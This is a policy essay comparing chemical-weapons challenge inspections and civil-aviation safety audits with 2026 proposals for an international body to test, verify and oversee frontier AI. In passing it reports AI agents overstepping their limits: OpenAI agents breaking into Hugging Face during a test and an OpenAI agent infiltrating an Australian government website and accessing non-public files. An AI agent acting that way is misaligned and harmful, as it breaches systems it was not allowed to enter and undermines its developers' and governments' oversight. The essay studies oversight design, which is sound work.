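Chemical plants have trade secrets too, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Under it, the OPCW should ask only for the information it needs and share it internally only with staff who need it. In routine inspections, inspectors look at buildings and equipment, interview staff, read records and take samples, but only within an agreed mandate. Officials from the inspected state may watch them work. By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections.

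A *challenge inspection* is much more intrusive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It must allow access to establish the relevant facts, but may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

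This arrangement is called managed access. Officials can limit what inspectors see, such as by covering a sensitive machine or logging off a computer. If they offer less than full access, they must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to show that the state is complying. The inspectors then assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, so there is a record if an official hides too much. The report goes to every party to the treaty, not only to the OPCW's 41-member executive council.

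### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless at least three-quarters of all council members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Most international bodies, by contrast, investigate only if enough members agree.

The difference matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. Suppose that 39 council members can vote, of which 12 favour an inspection, 20 oppose it and seven abstain:

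| Rule | Votes required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of all members can stop an inspection | 31 against | 20 < 31, inspection goes ahead |
| A majority of all members must approve an inspection | 21 in favour | 12 < 21, no inspection |
| Two-thirds of all members must approve, the council's usual rule for matters of substance | 28 in favour | 12 < 28, no inspection |

The example has 39 voters because neither the state that requests the inspection nor the state it suspects may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, opponents need 31 of the remaining 39 votes to stop the inspection, so nine abstentions are enough to let it go ahead. If the inspection instead needed 21 approvals, 19 abstentions would be enough to prevent it, even if all the other members voted for it.

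A government could abuse the rule by requesting an inspection to harass a rival or learn its secrets. The council may block a request only if it considers it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. If the council later decides that a state abused the procedure, it can consider making that state pay some of the cost.

### Why nobody has used it

By 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, although some governments suspected violations. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for inspectors. Iran denied the accusations. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme. Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison, but never formally raised the programme there as a case of non-compliance.

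Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks governments feared both the political risks and the chance that an inspection that went badly would damage the procedure itself. The second fear tends to reinforce itself, because each year without an inspection makes the first inspection more momentous.

The clearest test came during the war in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and under threat of Western military strikes. The executive council gave inspectors there the even stronger power to visit any site that another state identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The council could not stop such a visit, but no state requested one.

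When new chemical attacks were reported in 2014, the OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission and a team to examine Syria's declaration, both with the Syrian government's consent. This was quicker and less confrontational than using the treaty's procedures, but governments had not agreed on rules for either body in advance. Syria and Russia later criticised the mission's methods, its choice of witnesses and laboratories, and its findings on a chlorine attack. Trapp argues that using agreed treaty procedures would have weakened such objections.

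The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some violations, and a count of inspections would not show this effect. But a state that expects nobody to request one has little reason to fear the voting rule. An AI body could reduce this problem by routinely holding short-notice inspections, perhaps on a fixed schedule or by lot, so that no government has to accuse another to start one.

### Naming the attackers

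Until 2018 the OPCW could report whether somebody had used chemical weapons but not who had used them, according to UN News (2018). A separate body that the Security Council had created with the OPCW did name perpetrators and blamed Syrian forces for some attacks. Russia then vetoed proposals to extend that body's mandate.

Britain and its allies took the matter to a special conference of the treaty's parties, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference adopted OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which led to an Investigation and Identification Team. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. If consensus fails, substantive decisions need two-thirds of those voting, which here meant 71 of 106.

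In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018), Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" and accused the sponsors of politicising the organisation. Opponents also thought that the decision effectively amended the treaty and encroached on the Security Council. They carried the dispute into the next budget, which needed a vote of 99 to 27, although many UN bodies normally pass their budgets by consensus.

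The team collects evidence but is not a court. It can share its material with a UN body that helps national prosecutors, and the treaty's parties decide how to respond to the state involved. In 2021, after the team had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the parties suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was modest for using poison gas, but Syria had at last faced a formal consequence for what inspectors found.

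The episode is encouraging for anyone who expects a great power to obstruct an AI body, because the treaty's members strengthened their own agency despite a veto in the Security Council. But doing so took a widely accepted ban, a clear-cut atrocity and several years of dispute.

### Would inspection work for AI?

In 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed that an agency like the IAEA should inspect the most powerful AI systems. The strongest argument for the proposal is that inspectors would no longer have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The same year, Hausenloy and Dennis doubted that the UN had the technical capacity to regulate AI.

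In his analysis of weapons inspection, Trapp writes that checking by counting is fairly simple when the items are few, easy to detect and dependent on raw materials or parts that somebody can control. Uranium meets these conditions reasonably well, but chemicals mostly do not, so the OPCW relies on risk assessment and spot checks.

The physical equipment is the easiest part of AI to count. A treaty could require governments to declare large data centres, the chips inside them and the companies using them to train frontier models. Because computing power is concentrated in the United States and China, inspectors would have relatively few places to visit.

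The trained model is much harder to track, because it is software and can be copied without changing the original. If somebody removes 50 kg of uranium from a store, inspectors can discover the loss. With a model, an inspector might find the declared copy where it should be and still not know how many others exist.

Inspectors also cannot tell from counting chips what a model does or how carefully its developer supervises it. A chip count would not have exposed the trouble among OpenAI's agents in May 2026. To find it, inspectors would have needed records of the test runs and the agents' messages, and enough expertise to recognise what was wrong. Other checks would require direct access to the model and to the developer's test results, including those it chose not to publish.

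Governments would therefore have to require companies to declare more than equipment. A reasonable declaration might also cover the following:

- frontier models in training or internal use, including those not yet on sale
- the safety tests that developers had promised, with the full results
- serious incidents, and what the company changed afterwards

Inspectors could then choose some declarations to verify in detail, as the OPCW does with chemical plants.

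Secrets would be harder to protect in an AI inspection than at a nuclear plant. An inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build the plant's best equipment, but testing a model may require access to what the company wants to protect. Logging off the computers would make the tests impossible. One possible compromise is for inspectors to test the model on the company's premises and take away only their results. They would also need a way to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company was using.

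Twelve hours' notice would also be too long, because a developer could delete incriminating logs in minutes, whereas removing every trace of a chemical can be difficult. The law would have to require companies to preserve records from the start, much as the IAEA's statute allows the agency to require operating records at nuclear plants.

Another problem AI shares with chemistry is that new products keep appearing, and the OPCW has dealt with this sensibly. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those nobody has discovered yet. Inspectors use lists of specific chemicals for routine work, but an unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon. Governments first began amending these lists only after the Salisbury attack. A list of dangerous AI models updated that slowly would be useless, so an AI treaty would need a similarly broad definition and a technical body with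 the power to update the details.

Finding inspectors could be just as difficult. The OPCW had to relax its limits on length of service and rehire former inspectors for its work in Syria. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with the companies it was inspecting, and people who moved between them would create conflicts of interest.

The political differences are at least as serious as the technical ones. The United States and Russia accepted inspection of chemical weapons they had agreed to destroy, under a ban that applied to both. Neither the United States nor China wants to give up frontier AI, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A treaty might have a better chance if it covered only a few dangers that both governments fear, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons.

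Without such a treaty, no UN-hosted body could enter a data centre without permission. But such a body could adopt the reversed voting rule for inquiries that rely on public evidence and voluntary testimony. Any member state could ask for an inquiry into a serious AI incident, and it would begin unless three-quarters of the members voted against it within a few days. The states involved would have no vote, and the many governments that prefer to stay neutral could let the inquiry proceed by not voting.

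## Audits that became public: the civil aviation agency

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the governments that are supposed to inspect airlines, rather than inspecting airlines itself. It scores each country and publishes the result. People often propose overseeing AI companies in the same indirect way. ICAO's results were confidential at first and became public about a decade later, which allows a rough comparison of governments' behaviour before and after. Publication seems to have helped with the worst-performing governments, but much of the pressure on governments came from American and European restrictions on other countries' airlines.

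### From volunteers to compulsory audits

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, members must recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Careless officials in one country can therefore endanger passengers in many others. In 1995 some governments complained that ICAO had no way of telling which members were doing their job, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. ICAO began offering voluntary, donation-funded assessments and showed the results only to the state concerned.

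ICAO carried out 67 assessments within two years and found that weak supervision was a worldwide problem. Warwick reported that about 85 states, fewer than half of ICAO's members, asked for an assessment.

In 1998 the ICAO Assembly, in which every member sits, made audits compulsory from January 1999. Governments disagreed about who should see the results. Blumenkron (2009), in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization’s Universal Safety Oversight*, counts 41 states in favour of releasing audit information. Another 53, all African, wanted compulsory audits but confidential findings. The Assembly settled by consensus on a vague promise of "greater transparency". Every member then had to sign the same agreement with ICAO, without altering it.

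### Hundreds of questions and one score

Before an audit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its aviation industry and a checklist of how far it complies with ICAO's standards. Auditors then visit and work through a fixed list of "protocol questions", each based on the convention, a standard or ICAO guidance. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The questions cover eight areas, including aviation law, pilot licensing, airports and accident investigation.

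Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. Questions on aircraft design, for example, don't apply to a country that builds no aircraft. The country's score, called "effective implementation", is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. The country then writes a plan to correct its faults, and its score rises only after ICAO has checked the evidence that it fixed them.

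Every question counts equally, which can make a score misleading. A country that fails 35 of 700 questions gets 95%, whether the failures concern training records or the checks an airline must pass before carrying passengers. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

Between audits, ICAO can send a state a mandatory request for information, a power the AI panel lacks. If the state doesn't reply fully and on time, ICAO can record that as a finding against it.

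ICAO also schedules its visits by risk, considering each country's air traffic and earlier results, whereas the Human Rights Council reviews every state equally often. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, and those 187 supervise 99% of international air traffic. It had not audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen.

ICAO's most serious finding is a *significant safety concern*. It means a state is letting an airline or another licensed operator work without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO notifies the state within 15 days of the visit and sets a deadline. If the state misses it, ICAO tells all its members.

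Since January 2014, ICAO has also put unresolved concerns on its public website, with a 90-day delay for new ones. The public can see which country and which area of aviation a concern involves, but only governments can read the details. By October 2013, before any concerns were public, governments had resolved 30 of the 46 that ICAO had identified, according to ICAO's *Mécanisme de partage des SSC non résolus avec le public* (2013). Haiti, by contrast, took from December 2012 to October 2019 to resolve a concern about how it certified airlines, according to ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019). The concern was public for most of that time.

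### How governments gave up secrecy

ICAO opened the results in stages:

| Period | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assessments, before 1999 | Only the assessed state |
| First compulsory audits, from 1999 | The audited state, with summaries for other governments on a secure website by 2002 |
| Wider audits, from 2005 | All member governments, in full |
| By July 2008 | The public, at least as a one-page chart for each audited state |
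| From January 2014 | The public could also see unresolved significant safety concerns |

The change came partly because some governments were ignoring their audits. In 2004 France's representative on ICAO's council complained that more and more states had made little progress in correcting their faults, and he proposed releasing the audit reports in full.

Aviation chiefs discussed publishing audit results at a conference in Montreal in March 2006. Six African states, Panama and Cuba objected that bad results would hurt their airlines or tourism, FlightGlobal reported. The council's president, Assad Kotaite, offered them two years to improve before their results became public, and within half an hour the objectors supported the plan. Many also asked for help to pay for the improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission replied that they would help only states that agreed to disclosure.

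Each government still had to consent, but ICAO would name any that refused. In March 2008 six had not agreed, including Iran and Zimbabwe, but by July every audited state had. Far fewer governments have published their full reports under the anti-corruption convention. However, the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) pointed out that ICAO's members could choose how much to reveal, and that some released only the one-page chart.

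### Did publication make governments fix more?

Blumenkron thinks it did, and describes transparency as a "quasi-enforcement" power for an agency that has no real one. The figures support this only in part:

| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Members audited | 97% by August 2001 | 93% by the end of 2010, 97% by January 2025 |
| States missing an audit, a correction plan or a follow-up visit | 26 in March 2006 | 9 in July 2008 |
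| Average score on licensing, flight operations and airworthiness | 71% at the first audit, 87% at the follow-up | 72% to 83% in 2024, depending on the subject |
| Average score on all subjects | 58% for 90 states audited in 2005–08 | 62% in 2014 and 69% in 2024, for 159 states |

Almost every state was already taking part before the results became public, so publication could do little to raise participation. The requirement to take part probably explains the high participation better than publicity does, since many governments had not requested an assessment when it was voluntary. The 93% figure comes from the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

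The fall from 26 laggard states to nine is the best evidence in favour of publication, though it overstates the change. ICAO had scheduled but not yet carried out audits of two of the states it no longer counted. It audited three others within two months of the Montreal conference, so it had probably arranged those visits beforehand. But several governments that had ignored ICAO for years did submit plans or accept auditors after 2006.

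Governments made their largest measured improvement under the old rules. ICAO had revisited 152 states by July 2004 and found that the share of requirements they were failing had fallen from 29.3% to 13.3%. The first audits had picked up many basic faults, which may have been easier to correct than those that remained. The sample also left out states that ICAO had been unable to revisit, which were often the weakest. The results were not wholly secret either, because other governments could read the summaries.

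Several other things changed at about the same time:

- **New standards.** ICAO widened its audits in 2005 to cover almost all its safety standards, and has revised the questions since. The later scores therefore come from a different and probably harder test.
- **Technical help.** ICAO's assistance bureau was running about 120 projects a year on an average annual budget of $55 million.
- **Accidents.** A series of crashes made disclosure more urgent in 2005, according to FlightGlobal's *Accident spate injects new urgency into body’s efforts*.
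- **Foreign restrictions.** The United States was already restricting airlines from badly supervised countries, and the European Union passed its own law on banning unsafe airlines three months before the Montreal conference.

Blumenkron accepts that transparency cannot be judged apart from the rest of the system. The evidence doesn't show that publication made the average government correct its faults faster.

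Between 2014 and 2024, repeat audits raised a country's public score in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and lowered it in 39, by an average of 15. Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7% in 2017 to 61.9% in a late 2025 audit, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI y queda por debajo de meta mundial*.

Premium Times' *Nigeria improves in aviation safety rating to 91.4% after ICAO audit* (2026) reports that Nigeria's score, by contrast, rose from 70% in 2023 to a provisional 91.4% in April 2026. But the new score came from a follow-up mission, which checks whether a state has fixed known faults, so it is more likely than a new audit to raise a score.

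Governments have also improved their rules and organisation more than their enforcement. From 2014 to 2024, scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems rose by only 3.7. The score for resolving safety problems had reached just 57%. An audit of AI regulators could easily show the same pattern, since a government can pass a law or open an AI office long before its officials can challenge a developer.

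It is harder still to show that the audits prevented crashes. ICAO has found that countries with higher scores tend to have fewer accidents, but richer countries also have newer aircraft and better airports. Worldwide, fatal accidents on scheduled passenger flights fell by 38%, from 1.3 per million departures in the late 1990s to 0.8 in 2000–04, before the audits became public. Blumenkron incorrectly gives this fall as "just over 60%". In Africa the rate rose from 3.6 to 5.0. ICAO credits its audits with part of the long-term improvement, along with better technology and other safety measures.

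Even with standards and audits, governments leave some duties undone. ICAO expects them to publish a final report on an accident within a year if possible. Of 268 accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 140 had completed investigations, according to AVweb's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (2026).

### Penalties from Washington and Brussels

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline, but countries with large markets can refuse to let an airline in. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating how well other countries supervised their airlines. It acted after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, killing 73 people. Countries that meet ICAO's standards are in Category 1 and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start services to the United States or add routes to it.

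The European Union instead lists individual airlines, although it has sometimes banned nearly every airline from one country. In July 2008 the list had 156 airlines, mostly from poorer states.

In Bovens's terms, ICAO supplies information and judgement, and others impose the consequences. Airlines bear the penalty even when their government is at fault, so they have a strong reason to demand a better regulator. South African officials treat a high ICAO score as necessary for keeping international routes, according to Business Day's *SA ranks eighth globally in world's safest aviation systems* (2026).

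However, these penalties only loosely track ICAO's scores. The FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2 in 2019, when the country's public ICAO score was 89.7%. In 2008 Paraguay was in Category 2 although ICAO's follow-up had found it failing none of the requirements, while Hungary was in Category 1 with 24% unmet. Both ICAO figures were at least four years old by then, so Paraguay's supervision may have worsened.

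Blumenkron and the air law scholar Paul Dempsey suspect that politics and trade also influenced the ratings. Venezuela, for example, regained Category 1 after threatening in 2006 to stop flights by US airlines. Restrictions can also shift routes to US and European airlines. Blumenkron would prefer governments to rely on ICAO's audits and spend the money on correcting faults, but concedes that the lists have encouraged states to comply.

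### Who controls the agency

The ICAO Assembly elects 36 states to the agency's council every three years, in three categories:

- states of chief importance in air transport
- states that contribute most to the facilities that international flights rely on
- states chosen so that every major region has a seat

The first two favour countries with large aviation industries.

The council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of 36. Under the Chicago Convention, a standard then takes effect unless a majority of all members, now 97 of 193, register disapproval. States that stay silent therefore help the standard take effect, just as they help challenge inspections of chemical plants go ahead. A government that cannot follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

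Draft standards first go to the Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts nominated by governments and appointed by the council. Governments also lend ICAO some of its auditors, and some of these governments keep their own lists of unsafe airlines or countries.

Michael Milde, another air law scholar, questioned whether the council could speak for ICAO's whole membership when it decided to circulate audit summaries. It had only 33 members at the time, fewer than 18% of the total, and Milde considered the decision's legal force dubious. Blumenkron replies that many states belong to groups that take turns holding a seat, so the council represents just over half the members. This reply is weak because a state waiting for its turn has no vote. It matters more that the whole Assembly had already called for greater disclosure, and that each government later consented to public release.

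Industry has some influence too. Airbus, Boeing and the airlines' trade association helped write a global safety plan that the 2006 conference adopted. They would find it much harder to change one country's score, because auditors work from fixed questions and must link each finding to one of those questions.

Political disputes may be a bigger problem. ICAO's legal director has said that geopolitical tensions increasingly distract its governing bodies and complicate work on common standards, according to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026).

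### What frontier AI lacks

ICAO's auditors could rely on detailed standards that governments had already agreed, and when a government failed an audit, its airlines risked losing business. As of late 2026, frontier AI has no international equivalent of these standards or this commercial pressure.

Developers still set their own safety thresholds, and governments have not agreed on how a company should contain a model under test. Auditors could ask whether a country has an AI regulator, but they would have little basis for judging whether the regulator had approved the right safety measures.

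Audits of AI regulators could start with questions that need less technical agreement, such as whether the regulator employs people who can understand a developer's test results, and whether it has ever made a company change anything. ICAO's record suggests scoring enforcement separately from legislation, so that a government with good laws cannot hide weak enforcement.

A market penalty would be harder to create. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine developers that break its rules, but it applies to one market and punishes companies for their own conduct. A proposed certification scheme for AI would shut out companies whose home governments supervise them badly, but no major market does this now.

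The balance of power is also different for frontier AI. American and European aviation penalties mostly hit smaller or poorer countries whose airlines needed access to rich markets. The governments audited over AI would chiefly be those of the United States and China, whose companies' models many other countries want. The European Union may be large enough to credibly threaten exclusion, but excluding those models would also deprive its own businesses of the best systems.

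A ban on a model would be harder to enforce than a ban on an airline, because an aircraft has to land, while people can reach a model over the internet. The ban would work best on customers that cannot easily hide what they use, such as banks, hospitals and government departments.

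## Proposals for a new international institution for frontier AI

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for an international institution that could set safety standards for frontier AI and verify that developers meet them. In November Guterres asked every government to agree on a global framework, with independent oversight, within a year. Neither the governments nor Guterres settled who would sit on such a body, how it would vote or what information it could access. Researchers have worked out many of these details, though mostly for bodies outside the UN. The US government rejects any global regulator.

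### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
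- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but none from the Security Council's five permanent members. By November the Commission and 32 states had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

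Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the institution as part of the UN framework. The statement it reports on is vaguer, since it asks UN members to explore creating one and they could decide to put it elsewhere. The proposed duty to test models before deployment would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. Developers also need rules on how to contain a model while they test it.

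### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres told governments to develop a framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents.

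Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation. That is hard to reconcile with independent oversight. If each government supervises its own companies, the oversight will be only as independent as the national regulator. Any other overseer will need a legal right to information.

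| Design question | Call for Control | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Not specified | "Globally inclusive" |
| Decision rule | Not specified | Not specified |
| Access | "Sufficient" for qualified evaluators | Independent evaluation, extent not specified |
| Publication | Shared incident reports, audience not specified | Basic transparency, details not specified |
| Follow-up | States meet when AI crosses a threshold | Not specified |

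According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the summit's closing statement was a political appeal with no firm funding, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres's successor will inherit the November 2027 deadline, which falls during the Assembly session that will review the AI panel and the dialogue.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to switch off models it buys. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. A government could write this condition into its own contracts without any new institution, although a small customer may struggle to get a company to accept the clause.

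### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, he said that the United States was well ahead of China and that he would not stifle a technology he considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He added that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

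His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a different argument to the Security Council the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted UN bodies to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. He had already told the Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected international efforts at centralised control, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

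The UN lacks expertise, as Kratsios says, but this could equally be a reason to give it some. A former OECD chief of staff suggests in IPS Journal deciding what an AI body needs to do and then giving it the experts and budget to do it. Sharing best practices would also do little for a country that wants to know why an American company's agents entered its systems.

The United States is more willing to deal directly with China. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and Berliner Zeitung later reported that they were setting up a hotline. This suits both governments because neither has to show anything to a third country.

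China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries needed better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI. He wanted them to give equal weight to development and security. His position is more favourable to the UN than the American one, but it does not commit China to letting anyone examine a Chinese developer.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. It would be separate from the UN and include only states that chose to join. It could help members share technology and agree on standards, but it would have no authority over American companies unless the United States joined, which seems very unlikely.

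### The Security Council hears from the companies

Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio spoke at the Security Council session that France convened on 23 September. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

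As the Council met, the Australian prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Altman was an invited speaker with no duty to account for this, and Australia had no seat on the Council.

The IPS Journal article complains that, apart from state delegates, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke. It also notes that the Council's peace and security mandate excluded subjects such as jobs and inequality. Many members said the Council should not encroach on other UN agencies.

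Only 15 states sit on the Council, and the United States or China could veto any order to hand over its own developers' records.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had turned common standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Trager and his co-author Ranjit Lall later helped write the Oxford plan for a council of forty states.

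The standards could require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. A licensed data centre could not supply computing power to an unlicensed developer.

Trager and colleagues wanted frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society on the board. They did not choose a voting rule, but listed several ways to give powerful states more influence, including weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus. Any of these could make it harder to withdraw a certificate from the United States or China. The article in IPS Journal points to the "consensus minus one" rule used for country assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Under that rule, a state could not block its own assessment alone, but could do so with one ally.

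Trager and colleagues thought that technical secrets would probably spread if an international body examined the most advanced firms, so under their proposal only the home regulator would normally see a company's secrets. Their proposed organisation would monitor companies directly only at the request of the companies' government, which would help countries that could not afford a regulator. This would protect dangerous information fairly well, but other countries would have to trust the home regulator's account of what it found.

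Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that failed to adopt them would risk losing its own certificate. This is a clever answer to the usual problem of governments leaving enforcement to one another. However, Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

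The organisation's proposers were unsure whether to make it part of the UN. The Security Council's permanent members had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge. The alternatives were an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups.

### An agency built in stages

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wanted an International AI Agency that would eventually inspect companies' data centres. It would develop in five stages:

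1. Governments' AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and testing methods.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency monitors whether companies follow the safeguards.
5. Auditors begin visiting the largest data centres.

Monitoring could start by comparing what a company promised with what it did. Later, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply would suggest the chip was busy with undeclared work, without revealing what the work was. This would protect trade secrets but tell the auditor almost nothing about how an AI agent was behaving.

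Belfield thought the most likely members were the United States and its allies, without China. The obstacles to Chinese membership were general rivalry, China's objections to American chip controls, and fears of espionage. The plan has no voting rule. The agency would begin outside the UN but could later sign an agreement with it, as the IAEA did.

Under a companion treaty, members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This could put pressure on importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would put little pressure on the United States, which dominates the supply chain along with a few allies. China already faces chip controls, so the treaty could threaten it with little more, but could offer it a way to get those controls loosened.

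The plan would also be slow. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree its model inspection rules. The plan also assumes that AI progress will still need huge amounts of computing power. If developers learn to train frontier models with far less, inspectors will have much more trouble finding them.

### A treaty run by two countries

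*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely. Under the treaty, existing AI would mostly stay in use.

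The treaty would limit the number of calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The three designs that use such thresholds would treat the same model differently. Training a new model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, would break this treaty. The model would need a licence under the threshold that Trager and colleagues gave as an example, and would attract no extra scrutiny under the 10²⁶ threshold that Belfield describes.

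Any country could join the treaty, but only the United States and China would initially sit on the Executive Council, which could add members later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. The head of that body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

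These vetoes would improve safety in some decisions and reduce it in others. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve a monitored training run in writing before it started, so either side could block it. But the council also approves challenge inspections, and under the draft's consensus rule either country could apparently stop an inspection of itself. A state suspected of breaking the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, has no vote on whether inspectors come. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each country keep using satellites and other intelligence to check on the other.

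The technical body's inspectors would view a developer's training code and data under supervision. They could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. The articles on governance and training do not require the technical body to publish its findings.

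This design would have the strongest penalties of the four. The technical body could pause training, and members could impose sanctions or, if necessary, disrupt a dangerous project in another country.

The treaty would not be UN-hosted, and most countries would have no vote on how it worked. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt faster, but acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. Giving the United States and China control would remove one reason for them to refuse, but both want to win the AI race, which the treaty would require them to stop.

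### Reading the companies' answers

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed in October a much smaller body that could start without any government. Five to seven people, from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law, would judge developers' answers to three questions:

- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
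- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer would have to name a person, give a date and include a measurable number. It would also have to say whether anyone had used or tested a power to stop work. The body would publish the answer, its own judgement and the company's reply. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers.

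The body could not inspect a model or stop a company. It would ask who holds power rather than how the technology works, so the answers should contain few dangerous details. But this also means a company could give excellent answers about an unsafe system.

No company under review could have a seat, though participating companies would help pay for the body. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the body would need at least five contributors. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. The proposal does not specify how members would vote on a judgement. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

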